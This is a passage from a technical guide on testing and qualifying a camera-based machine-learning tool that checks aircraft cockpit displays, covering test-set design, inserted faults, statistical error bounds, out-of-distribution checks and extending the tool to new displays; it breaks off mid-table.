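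Covering every condition can conflict with keeping the test set representative, because a test set that matches the proportions expected in use would contain hardly any examples of a rare warning in a dim cockpit. A team can do both by sampling each condition heavily enough to estimate its error rate and then averaging these rates, weighted by the expected proportions. It should publish the separate rates as well as the average, because a customer may encounter the conditions in different proportions.

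De Cacqueray and colleagues decided in advance that each of the four lighting conditions would make up a quarter of the main datasets and that 10% of the images would contain no fighter. A display checker probably needs a larger share of images without a flag, since most steps in a test programme may require that none is present.

### Keeping recordings in one set

De Cacqueray and colleagues also require that each image belong to only one dataset. This is enough for separate photographs but not for video, where consecutive frames count as different images even though they may be practically identical.

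Suppose a team films one minute of a display at 30 frames per second and randomly assigns 70% of the 1,800 frames to training, 20% to validation and 10% to testing. Each test frame has two neighbours, a thirtieth of a second away. The probability that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A detector that has memorised its training frames will then do very well in the test. The team can prevent this by assigning each recording entirely to one set.

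Even separate recordings can be too similar. If a technician made all of them on one afternoon without moving the camera, the test does not show how well the detector works with a new installation. It is better to keep each laboratory session in one set and to test on sessions with a newly mounted camera. Images that a program generates from the same template also belong in the same set. Cappi and colleagues describe a similar problem with runways, where thousands of images of one runway are not very independent and may cause overfitting, while a few dozen may miss unusual cases.

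The developers should not have the test set. Durand and colleagues leave it with a quality or certification team and record every change to the images and labels, as engineers do for a design. An auditor can then use these records to confirm that no test image went into training. If the developers study the failures in a test set and retrain the detector on similar images, that set becomes development data and they need a new one.

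### Testing with faults that someone inserted

A tool that returned "pass" for every image would get a perfect score on a test set that contained only correct displays. The team needs faulty displays to measure false passes, and it has to create them because real defects are rare and unknown in advance.

The easiest way to create a test case that should fail is to change the expected state. For example, if the display correctly shows 200 knots and the test step expects 220, the tool should return a fail. A script can run thousands of such steps overnight. They test how well the tool reads and compares values, but they include no defects of appearance, because the display is working properly.

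To test for those, a team can build a special version of the display software with known faults. If it has no access to the software, it can edit screenshots and show them on the same screen in front of the same camera. Editing the camera images is easier still, but the altered area may lack the blur and noise of the surrounding image, so the tool may give a different result than it would for a real fault.

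| Inserted fault | Why the tool might pass it |
|---|---|
| A flag appears in normal flight | The detector misses it |
| A required flag is missing | The detector mistakes another red symbol for it |
| A flag is amber instead of red | The detector has one class for both colours |
| The altitude tape freezes for three seconds | The tool allows several failed checks before it returns a fail |
| The low-speed band starts 10 knots too low | The program checks only that the band is present |
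| Part of a digit is missing | Text recognition still returns the expected digit |

Defects from earlier projects, such as the frozen altimeter that Iqbal and colleagues found, are a good source.

Cappi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find faults. They ask experts which visual elements a person needs to recognise an object, which only help and which should make no difference. For the speed flag, the necessary elements might be its lettering, red colour and position, while the colour of the sky behind it should not matter. The team can remove or alter each necessary element in turn and check that the tool fails the display. They can also vary the irrelevant elements and check that the verdict stays the same.

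Someone has to confirm that each inserted fault is visible in the picture. Stefani and colleagues cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if the test runs the faulty code, the fault changes the program's state, and that change reaches the output. If a change to the display software has no effect on the picture in a given flight state, a pass is correct, and the team should not count it as a false pass.

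The false pass rate depends on which faults the team puts in the test data. Suppose the tool catches every wrong flag and passes every frozen tape. If the data contain 90 wrong flags and 10 frozen tapes, its false pass rate is 10%. If they contain 10 wrong flags and 90 frozen tapes, the rate is 90%. The team should report a separate rate for each kind of fault, and the scope should exclude the kinds the tool cannot detect.

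### How many images are enough

If the tool errs with probability p on each image, and the images are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tool makes no errors on n test images, its error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A tool with a higher error rate would have a more than 95% chance of making at least one error in the test. The approximation is good for a few dozen images or more. If the tool does make an error, the bound rises.

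| Independent images | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 18 | 15% | 24% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A tool that makes no errors on 60 images could therefore still get one image in 20 wrong. The team needs about 3,000 images with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error, to lower the bound to 0.1%.

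Rare classes have much weaker bounds. The 70/20/10 split leaves about two test images of ARTO's "Alert Message 5", and a detector that gets both right could still miss the message more than three times out of four. Even testing on all 18 examples would only lower the bound to 15%, and it would leave none for training.

A large total can hide such classes. If 3,000 images cover 50 symbols equally, each symbol has 60, so the bound is 0.1% for the average and about 5% for each symbol. A 95% bound is also too low up to one time in 20, so two or three of the 50 separate bounds may be wrong.

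These numbers apply separately to false alarms and false passes. A test with 3,000 correct displays and 60 faulty ones can show that false alarms are rare, but the upper bound on its false-pass rate is about 5%. If the 60 faults are split evenly among six kinds, the bound for each kind is 26%.

### Why video frames count for less

The formula for p_max assumes that each image is an independent chance for the tool to fail, but the detector's results often repeat from one video frame to the next. The 3,000 frames in 100 seconds of video at 30 frames per second therefore often do not amount to 3,000 independent tests.

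Statisticians use a rough correction for data that come in groups:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames in each recording, and r measures how similar the results within a recording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, 3,000 frames from ten recordings of 300 frames each are equivalent to about 97 independent images if r is 0.1, about 20 if r is 0.5, and only ten if r is 1. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, 14% or 26% respectively, instead of the 0.1% for 3,000 independent images.

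The correction is only a guide here, and a test without errors provides no data for estimating r. The cautious choice is to count recordings instead of frames. If the tool makes no errors in ten recordings, the upper bound on the share of recordings in which it would fail is 26%.

A script that sets a random flight state every ten seconds can produce 3,000 images with independent flight states in a little over eight hours. All of these images would share the same camera position, however, because the script cannot remount the camera. The team might therefore have 3,000 independent flight states but only five independent installations, and it should report both numbers.

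These bounds hold only for the conditions that the team sampled. Suppose the 3,000 images include no dimmed screens, but 5% of the steps in the real test programme use one. If the tool gets all of those steps wrong, its error rate in use is at least 5%, which is 50 times the bound. The team should therefore compare its coverage list with the scope before it quotes any bound.

### From a safety target to a required score

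Someone still has to decide which error rate is acceptable. De Cacqueray and colleagues require that a failure of their detector have no worse than minor effects and that its mean average precision meet a minimum, but they leave that minimum as a placeholder. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows one way to calculate such a number.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment leaves the detector an allowance of 4 missed warnings in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation. The detector processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on seven or more:

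P(missed sign) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

Here p is the probability of a miss in one image. If p is 10%, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. The result reaches the limit when p is about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 90% in testing, which is modest for a detector.

The calculation assumes that the 12 images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that images from a moving camera are not. In the worst case, the detector misses a sign in all 12 images or in none. With a recall of 90%, it would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai defends the assumption for setting requirements but not for checking them, and wants the finished system tested on realistic, correlated sequences. A team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to show by testing alone that the system meets the limit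 of 2 in 10,000.

Pai also calculates that the team needs 26,393 independent images to measure the detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. This is far more than 3,000 because the formula holds for any error rate and doesn't take into account that the expected rate is low. Pai mentions that a normal approximation could reduce the number. With an error rate of 10%, it gives about 6,800.

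Pai's method does not yet cover false detections or wrong labels, so Pai describes the resulting requirements as too optimistic. Requirements for a display checker need to cover both errors, since either can cause a false pass when a required flag is missing. More broadly, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models and for new standards specific to AI.

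A ground test tool has no allowance per flight to start from, but a team can begin with the number of defects it expects. Suppose that earlier test campaigns found about 20 display defects each, and the team wants at most a 5% chance that the tool passes any of them. If the tool passes each defect with probability m, and the errors are independent, then

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − m)^20

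This stays below 5% if m is at most 0.25%. To support that figure, the team would need to test the tool on about 1,200 independent faulty displays without a false pass.

If a later test by a different method catches 90% of the remaining defects, m can be ten times higher, and about 120 faulty displays are enough. The team can use this smaller number only if the later test is independent, which rules out a test with the same detector.

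## Checking inputs at run time and withholding a verdict

Test results apply only to images from within the scope, so the tool needs to detect images from outside it. The simplest checks compare facts, such as a software version, with the written scope. More complex ones estimate how unfamiliar an image looks. A team should start with the simple checks, because they are more reliable and can reject an image from an out-of-scope display even when it looks normal.

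### A third outcome besides pass and fail

A tool that can only return "pass" or "fail" has to give one of these answers for an unsuitable image too. With a third outcome, "no verdict", it can work like this:

1. If an input check fails, the tool returns "no verdict" and stores the image and the reason.
2. Otherwise, it compares the display with the expected state and returns a pass or a fail.

An engineer then looks at every step that has no verdict and records the result. Until then, the step stays open and nobody can report that the whole test programme has passed.

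A failed input check does not prove that the image is out of scope, because a display defect can have the same effect. If the airspeed tape disappears, for example, a check of the layout will fail, and the missing tape is exactly the kind of fault the test should find. Engineers should therefore not discard such steps or repeat them until the tool returns an answer. Suppose the tool passes a faulty display 10% of the time and otherwise withholds its verdict. An operator who makes up to five attempts and stops at the first pass will get one with a probability of

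1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Repeating a step is reasonable after someone has found and corrected a cause outside the display, such as a loose camera mount. The log should still keep the first attempt.

### Is it the right display?

The tool should first compare the display's part number and software version with those listed in its scope. Both must match exactly, since nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether version 4.1.4 looks the same as version 4.1.3. The tool should preferably read both numbers from the display electronically, because an operator typing them in may copy them from the test plan, which names the display that should be there.

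The tool's own files need the same check. If someone loads the list of expected states for another aircraft type, the tool may check the low-speed band against the wrong starting speed, and nothing in the image will look unusual. The *VLS Project Report* (2022), by the company Daedalean and the FAA, describes a similar error in flight tests of Daedalean's landing system. On some approaches, the system gave wrong heights and distances because its database contained the wrong runway size. The camera images were fine, so checking them alone could not have revealed the error.

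An identity check can miss a software change if developers don't update the version number. Displays with the same part number may show different symbols, depending on which options the aircraft manufacturer has enabled. Where the display allows it, the tool can also compare a checksum, a short number calculated from the installed files that almost certainly changes if the files do.

### The camera and a reference screen

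The next checks concern the camera and the light. The tool can measure the camera's position using a test pattern with markers near the corners of the screen. The markers' separation in the image is inversely proportional to the camera's distance. If they are 1,500 pixels apart at 75 cm, they will be about 1,607 pixels apart at 70 cm and 1,406 at 80 cm. For a scope that permits 70–80 cm, the tool would accept any separation between 1,406 and 1,607 pixels.

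The viewing angle requires a different measurement, because turning a screen by 5 degrees makes its image only 0.4% narrower. Comparing the heights of the left and right edges is easier, because the turn brings one edge closer to the camera. On a screen 20 cm wide at a distance of 75 cm, the same turn makes the nearer edge look about 2.3% taller than the other, or 23 pixels in 1,000.

Ordinary software can also measure image quality. Daedalean and the FAA suggest measuring brightness, contrast, sharpness and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Their sample requirements include a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5. These limits depend on their camera and how they calculate each quantity, so a display team would have to find its own. The team should take its measurements on the test pattern, because the brightness of a live flight display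 changes with its content.

A reference screen tests the whole chain, from the camera to the verdict. The tool has to correctly read a screen with known content, including every flag in the scope, and then fail a screen with a deliberate fault. This check would have exposed a detector that cannot recognise any of the display's flags, even in a test programme that contains only absence checks. The display's own software should draw the reference screen, because a stored picture could have different fonts or symbols from those in the test.

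The team should repeat this test during the session and at the end. If the tool passes at 11:00 and fails at 11:15, all verdicts in between become "no verdict", because nobody knows when the camera moved. Testing more often takes more time but puts fewer verdicts at risk.

### Is the expected layout there?

During the test, the tool can check that large, stable items, such as the two tapes and the attitude indicator on a primary flight display, are where they should be. ARTO does a simple version of this check by discarding any video frame that doesn't show exactly two screens. Barbano and colleagues included this rule for moments when the pilot's head or a change in the light obstructs the view.

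Discarding a frame only partly withholds a verdict, because the software still produces a result for each second from the remaining frames. An engineer may not notice how few frames that result is based on. A test tool could instead require, for example, at least 25 usable frames out of 30 and withhold its verdict if there are fewer.

ARTO reports flags and red messages that match nothing on its list as "detected but not recognized". This is closer to a proper third outcome, because an engineer then checks the video. Barbano and colleagues did not extend this output to messages in other colours, which are brighter and caused no such problem when visibility was good. That is sensible for the cockpit they worked on, but another display may show an amber message that is not on the list, and ARTO could not match it even in perfect light.

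The published rules suggest the following results for wrong displays and unexpected content:

| Input | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Another cockpit, with two screens in view | The software accepts the frames |
| The right cockpit, but with a new symbol on the screen | The software accepts the frames, and the symbol gets an old label or none |
| A new red message unlike any on the list | "Detected but not recognized" |
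| A new red message similar to one on the list | The software reports the old message |
| A new yellow message unlike any on the list | The software reports no message |
| A camera view that includes a third screen | The software discards the frames |

Both safeguards also depend on the detector. If it misses the area containing a new red message, text recognition never runs on that area, so the tool cannot report the message as unrecognised.

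### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

A display can pass all of these checks and still contain something new. An out-of-distribution score estimates how much an input differs from the model's training data, and the tool flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Three main families of scores work with a finished detector without retraining. They use the detector's confidence, a quantity called energy, or the distance between feature values.

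The simplest score is based on the highest class score:

U = 1 − max over k of score_k

The harmless red frame from the earlier example has a "red flag" score of 0.90 and a U of only 0.10, so it looks familiar.

The energy score combines the weighted sums z for all classes, before the detector converts them into scores between 0 and 1:

E = −ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Low energy indicates a familiar input. If the sums for the red frame are 2.2 for "red flag" and −3 for "yellow flag", its energy is about −2.2. A thin white arc, with −3 for both classes, has an energy of about 2.3 and looks much less familiar. Energy therefore takes more of the output into account than U does, but errors in the detector's output affect both scores. If a bolder frame raises the "red flag" sum to 4.4, U falls to 0.01 and the energy to −4.4, so both scores make the frame look even more familiar.

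A distance score compares the features h inside the network with those of the training images. In a simplified form, the distance from class k is

D_k² = sum over i of (h_i − m_ki)² / s_ki²

Here m_ki and s_ki are the mean and standard deviation of feature i over the training examples of class k. The tool uses the distance to the nearest class. The full Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. Suppose a feature for redness averages 4 for real red flags, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bold frame with a value of 8 is eight standard deviations away, so the distance score identifies it as unusual, although U and the energy do not.

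A distance score can be misleading because its features come from the same network. For instance, training may have made the network insensitive to small differences in lettering. Two fonts would then have almost the same features, and the distance would stay small even if the text recognition program confuses some letters in the new font.

### Why object detectors are harder to guard than image classifiers

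An image classifier always assigns a label to the whole image, which a filter can score. But a detector may return nothing, leaving a filter that scores detections with nothing to score. This is a serious gap for absence checks, which pass when the detector finds nothing.

Training also encourages a detector to miss new symbols. Montoya and colleagues explain that it teaches the detector to find the known classes and to ignore other objects along with the background.

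A score for the whole image may miss a small new item. *UNI-OOD*, a 2026 paper on scoring objects and images together, criticises most existing methods for assuming that an image contains one dominant object, but a flight display contains dozens of items. A new flag that covers 1% of the screen may hardly change the score, because the image as a whole would still look like an ordinary flight display.

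Flags have fixed positions on a display, so the tool can crop the image to each position and use a classifier to choose between "flag" and "no flag". Every crop, even an empty one, then gets an answer and a score. This works only if the camera stays in place, and the classifier will miss a flag that appears in the wrong position, so the tool still needs the detector.

Another option is to predict the misses directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for a YOLOv8 person detector. It labels an image "safe" if the detector finds everyone in it and "unsafe" otherwise, then tests how well different methods predict the label. It uses 64,115 photographs for training, 2,693 for validation and six other collections with a different appearance, including cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather. A display team could label its images in the same way, but it would need many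 examples in which the detector misses a flag, and a good detector produces few.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually report two figures for an unfamiliarity score. For FPR95, they set the threshold so that the filter accepts 95% of detections in familiar images, then measure the share of detections in unfamiliar images that it accepts. A lower value is better. AUROC is the probability that a random detection from the unfamiliar images gets a higher score than one from the familiar images. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%.

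The standard benchmark for detectors uses models trained either on 20 everyday classes or on road traffic. The unfamiliar images come from two photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages, and are supposed to contain none of the known classes, so every detection in them counts as an error. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports results on this benchmark for VOS, a method that creates artificial unknown examples during training. On the COCO images, VOS lowered FPR95 by 13.40% for everyday objects and by 12.76% for road traffic, compared with a method that generates its examples with a second neural network.

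Such results leave out every image in which the detector finds nothing. Montoya and colleagues counted these for Faster R-CNN, with and without VOS:

| Detector and training images | No detections in OpenImages set | No detections in COCO set |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday objects | 27% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS, everyday objects | 24% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN, road traffic | 59% | 45% |
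| Faster R-CNN with VOS, road traffic | 54% | 40% |

The improvement for road traffic therefore excludes about 40% of the unfamiliar images. A filter could have an excellent FPR95 on this benchmark even if the detector missed most of the new objects. The figures also do not measure whether a detection is in the right place. In one example, the detector misses the camels in an image and mistakes something else for a car. If the filter rejects the "car", its result improves even though the camels remain undetected.

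Another flaw has the opposite effect and may make some filters look worse in published results than they are. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images contain known classes, such as people or dining tables, and the benchmark counts correct detections of them as errors. He et al. estimate that this affects around 13% of the objects.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and built a new benchmark, with about 4,200 unfamiliar images for the everyday classes and 3,600 for road traffic. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a newer type of detector, and also counted the objects that each detector ignored. Unknown objects that resembled a known class were easier to find than less similar ones, but more likely to be given a known label.

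A better scoring formula may not help much. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, conclude that refining scores and thresholds brings "only incremental gains", and argue for changes to the whole development process. They propose their own alternative, so they have a reason to emphasise the weakness of scores. But the many images without any detections support their view, since no score can flag an object that the detector has missed. A display team should not rely on a filter that it has tested only on photographs. It can also test the filter on screenshots of other displays, which take fairly little work to collect because unsuitable images need no rectangles or labels.

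### Rejecting inputs in three aviation studies

Daedalean and the FAA put simple checks before complex ones. Ordinary software first uses the aircraft's approximate position to check whether the system is within its permitted area, and a runway database shows whether a runway could be in view. The image quality checks come next, and then the system uses a score based on an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task.

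The ensemble has four networks with the same design but different random starting values. Each receives a small crop of the camera image and estimates the runway's position and shape, and how uncertain those estimates are. For a familiar image, the four networks' estimates should be close together. The score combines the disagreement between networks with their individual uncertainties, and the system rejects the crop if the score is too high. The unsuitable crops for the test came from earlier flights, in which another network had reported runways where there were none.

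The report gives precision and recall for three thresholds. They make sense only if "positive" means an accepted crop, because recall rises with the threshold. On that reading, the results are:

| Threshold, relative to the 99th percentile of training scores | Valid crops rejected | Accepted crops without a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 0.9% | 12.4% |

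These results are good, but the researchers chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same images, and the project had no separate test set. The wrongly rejected runways were very far away, very close or hard to see, so the refusals were mostly at the limits of the permitted conditions. Similarly, a display checker would probably refuse most often on dim screens and small characters, the cases an engineer finds hardest to judge.

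On two flight-test approaches, the demonstration system, which had no out-of-distribution check at the time, locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. According to the report, the later version easily recognises the first case and gives no guidance. But the ensemble only examines crops in which another network has already reported a runway. The report does not evaluate a similar check for that first network, so the results do not cover runways that it misses. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model's uncertainty to monitor a landing system in operation.

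The system in *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, reads airport signs for a taxiing aircraft and compares the outputs of two detectors. The first is a YOLOv2 model trained on images from the FlightGear simulator, and the second is a Faster R-CNN model trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them in different programming languages. A monitor passes on the first detector's result only if both detectors report the same kind of sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

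The paper sets the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system is available more than 95% of the time. This threshold was therefore chosen to limit refusals, and the paper does not report how many wrong results the monitor stops. Readers cannot easily recalculate the threshold, because the paper gives the overlaps a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

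A second detector would help a display checker if the two make different mistakes, but not with a new flag that neither recognises, because both would return nothing and their outputs would match. Dmitriev and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection for later work.

The August 2026 study *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by making a complete list of inputs. In the experimental collision avoidance systems it covers, small neural networks replace a very large table of advice for pilots. The researchers ran the networks on every entry in the table and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, which was for 0.35% of the inputs in the horizontal system and 2.23% in the vertical one. The combined system therefore gives the right answer for every listed input. For values in between, it uses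 the nearest entry.

This method does not reject any inputs, because even a value far outside the table has a nearest entry. A separate check would have to stop such a value. A team also cannot list all camera images, since a greyscale crop of only 10 by 10 pixels has 256^100, or about 10^241, possible versions. But a display checker has some short lists, such as its software versions, pages and messages. A team could show the tool every listed message and store "no verdict" for those it confuses, such as the generator messages that differ by one digit.

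### Counting flags over a whole session

A score that is too unreliable for single frames may still reveal that a team has connected the wrong display. Suppose the score flags 5% of frames from the right display and 20% from a certain wrong one, and one session in 100 uses the wrong display. After one flagged frame, the probability that the display is wrong rises from 1% to only about 4%:

0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 3.9%

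Over 200 independent frames, the right display would produce about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

The wrong display would produce about 40 flags. The right display would reach 40 less than once in a trillion sessions, so a session with that many is almost certainly unusual in some way. The team could set an alarm at 20 flags. It would then get a false alarm in about one session in 400 and miss this wrong display about once in 20,000 sessions.

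Correlation between frames makes the result much less certain. Suppose the 200 frames come from ten recordings of 20 frames each, and the flags within a recording have a correlation of 0.5. The average is still 10 flags, but the standard deviation increases to

3.1 × √(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 10

Forty flags are now three standard deviations above the average instead of nearly ten. In the worst case, the score flags either all 20 frames in a recording or none. Forty flags then mean only that two of the ten recordings were unusual, and the probability of at least two is

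1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 8.6%

The same count would therefore occur in about one in 12 sessions with the right display. The alarm at 20 flags would be even worse, because a single unusual recording would trigger it, and about 40% of sessions would include at least one such recording.

Taking one frame from each test step, instead of many in a row, reduces the correlation but cannot remove it, because all frames in a session share the same camera position. The team should therefore set the alarm using complete sessions with the right display. If none of 60 such sessions triggers it, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 5% of sessions. The sessions should also contain similar test steps. A programme with many dim screens may produce 40 flags on the right display because the score flags dim screens more often.

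After an alarm, the tool should withdraw all verdicts from that session, and someone should find the cause. Session counts do not detect a display that looks the same but has different rules, such as one whose low-speed band starts at a different speed. They also do not detect a single new symbol that appears for a few seconds, because it adds too few flags.

### When refusals tempt people to switch the check off

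How often the tool withholds a verdict depends heavily on how it combines its checks. Suppose a test step has 30 frames, and the score wrongly flags 5% of frames. If one flagged frame is enough to withhold the verdict and the frames are independent, the tool withholds a verdict on 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, of steps. With four separate checks that each wrongly withhold a verdict on 2% of steps, the combined rate is about 8%. A team that tests each check on its own may not expect these combined rates.

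Even a 5% refusal rate leaves an engineer 50 of every 1,000 steps to check. At two minutes each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is acceptable if the tool has saved several days. The greater danger is that the engineer finds nothing wrong in the first 50 or 100 of these steps and then raises the threshold or turns the check off. Christensen and colleagues describe a similar problem in the cockpit, where the present collision avoidance system often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload. The Runway Sign Classifier's 95% availability target is the nearest published figure for an acceptable refusal rate, but it is a design requirement and doesn't measure what users tolerate.

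Nobody should be able to bypass the identity check or the reference screen during a test, because these checks rarely reject a correct setup, and when they do, the reason is easy to understand. An unfamiliarity score is less reliable, so it may be better to use it at first only for session-wide alarms, with a high threshold for individual steps. If the checks are part of the tool operational requirements, turning one off changes the tool that the team qualified. The software should therefore require a named person's approval to turn off a check and record that approval with the results.

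The team can use inserted faults to measure whether a score is worth its refusals. It runs the tool on the faulty displays without the score, collects the false passes, and counts how many the score would have withheld. If the score refuses 5% of correct steps and half of the false passes, the extra work is probably worthwhile. If it refuses 5% of both, it is no better than having the engineer check steps at random, and the team can switch it off.

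## Moving the tool to another display

When the identity check rejects a display, the team can leave that display to its engineers or extend the tool's scope to include it. Extending the scope can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months, depending on how much has changed.

### From request to new scope

1. **Compare.** Someone other than the person who wants the extension goes through the scope line by line and marks each line "same", "different" or "unknown". Unknown lines count as different.
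2. **Stop relying on the affected verdicts.** The tool returns "no verdict" for everything outside the old scope, and engineers check those steps. Earlier verdicts on the old display remain valid.
3. **Choose a route.** The team decides whether to keep, retrain or replace the model, and sets the error rates it will accept before it sees any results.
4. **Gather evidence.** Trial runs on the new display include inserted faults, and their verdicts do not count towards the test programme.
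5. **Reissue the scope.** The new version lists only the checks that met the limits, together with the exact weights, message lists and thresholds the team tested.

The comparison resembles the impact assessment that EASA expects before anyone reuses a trained model in an aviation system. That assessment covers the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain, performance, documentation and licence. A display team could easily forget the last two, but a missing record of the training images can rule out an option that looks easy.

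The table applies the first step to two changes, using the specimen scope for the invented flight display.

| Scope line | Font update on the same display | A different aircraft's flight display |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Different: software 4.2.0 | Different: another part number |
| Page | Same | Different: includes an angle-of-attack gauge |
| Symbols | Same | Different: the speed flag reads IAS instead of SPD |
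| Fonts and colours | Different: font set C | Different |
| Simulated flight | Same | Different: up to 350 knots and 41,000 feet |
| Screen brightness and room light | Same | Unknown: nobody has measured the dimmest setting |
| Camera | Same | Same |
| Mounting | Same | Different: the wider screen fits in the picture only from 90 cm |
| Permitted checks | Flags and readouts need new evidence | All need new evidence, and the low-speed band starts at another speed |

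### The font update

The specimen scope does not allow the tool to be used at all with an unlisted software version or font, so engineers take over the whole test programme for now. The team first has to find out whether the font is the only change. It can take screenshots of both software versions in the same flight states and subtract one from the other. Any difference outside the characters needs an explanation. For example, a wider font may have forced the designers to enlarge a readout box, which may have moved the tape beside it.

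If only the characters differ, it makes sense to try the unchanged model. The team should also run the old software version on the same day with the same camera position. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the new font or from a change in lighting.

A quick trial can come before the full test. EASA wants the performance evaluation of a trained component to cover all pairs of operating parameters. For the specimen scope, 20 well-chosen images cover every permitted pair, while covering every full combination takes 84. If the tool fails on several of the 20, there is no need to spend a week on the rest.

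The team can test every value of the readouts. The speed readout runs from 0 to 250 knots and has 251 values. If the altitude changes in steps of 20 feet, its readout has 1,251 values up to 25,000 feet. Each screen shows both readouts, so 1,251 images cover every value of both under one set of conditions. The scope allows 14 combinations of brightness, room light and distance, which makes 17,514 images, or just under five hours of recording at one image per second.

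Suppose the tool sometimes reads the new "6" as an "8" at the greatest camera distance. Most of these errors cause false alarms. But if a step expects 180 knots and a faulty display shows 160, the same misreading makes the tool pass the step. The team could train the text recognition model on the new font, or it could restrict the camera distance to 70–75 cm and confirm the new limit with fresh recordings. The restriction is probably the better choice if the laboratory can work within that range, because it leaves the model unchanged.

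The flags need their own test, because their lettering has changed and their confidence scores may have fallen. The team has to test again with deliberately wrong and missing flags. It should also briefly retest the low-speed band, even though the band contains no text, because the network's result for one symbol also depends on the pixels around it.

### The different aircraft

Nearly every line has changed for the second display. EASA distinguishes between a change of installation, such as using an approved function at another airport, and a change of application, such as using an aircraft detector to find drones. For a change of installation, it expects different parameter ranges but no new parameters. The second aircraft's greater speeds and altitudes fit that description, but its angle-of-attack gauge does not, because finding one is a new task for the model.

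The team can still begin by running the unchanged model on a few hundred labelled images of the new display to see which abilities transfer. The model might find both tapes every time but miss a third of the flags and fail to detect the new gauge. The team will use these images to choose a route and probably for training, so it needs separate images for the final test.

With such a result, a sensible plan is to fine-tune a copy of the model for the second aircraft and keep the old weights for the first. Engineers continue to check the angle-of-attack gauge until the team has enough images of it. The team also needs a new message list, a new reference screen, and new limits for any unfamiliarity score, because the old limits would reject much of the new display.

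Someone also has to write new expected states, including the rule for the low-speed band, from the second aircraft's documents. One of the inserted faults should make the band start at the first aircraft's speed, to show whether the tool still applies the old rule.

The team could release the tool for the altitude readouts first and add the flags in a later version of the scope, rather than wait until everything works. Each release needs its own evidence, but the engineers get some help from the tool early, which reduces the temptation to use it unofficially.

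### Five routes compared

| Route | New data | What to retest | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Test images and inserted faults from the new display | The new display | The model has no class for a new symbol |
| Fine-tuned model | The same, plus labelled training images | The new display and every old display that will use the new weights | The model gets worse on the old display |
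| Separate model | A full training set and test set for the new display | The new display and the selection of the right model | There are too few images, or someone loads the wrong weights |
| One model for many cockpits | Training and test images from all of them | Every display, after each retraining | A good average hides a weak cockpit |
| No learned detector | A design file or data connection, and inserted faults | The new display | The data omit something that is visible, such as a dark button |

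The first route takes more work than it appears to if the model changes at all. Teams will want to lower the confidence threshold when the new display's flags score slightly below it. If both displays share that threshold, the old display then needs a retest too. Storing a separate threshold for each display avoids this.

The last route covers two methods. The first uses a toolkit such as CDST, which needs only the new design file to locate items in the new layout, but a font update can affect its text recognition as much as it affects ARTO's. The second reads the values from the aircraft's data instead of the displayed image. It works on any display with a data connection but cannot detect faults in what the display draws, so it is more useful alongside a camera than as a replacement.

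### How fine-tuning damages the old display

During fine-tuning, the training program works through the new images in batches. After each batch, it changes every adjustable weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error on the new images

This formula does not include the old display, so the program will make a change that improves results on the new display even if it ruins them on the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

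For example, suppose the "red flag" score depends on two features, h1 for redness and h2 for a thick outline. The weighted sum is z = −2 + 2 × h1 + 0 × h2, and the threshold is 0.5. Flags on the old display are red with a thin outline. The new display has red flags with a thick outline, and it also puts a harmless thin red frame around some values. Fine-tuning changes the weights to 0.5 and 2 so that the model ignores the frames.

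| Item | h1 | h2 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
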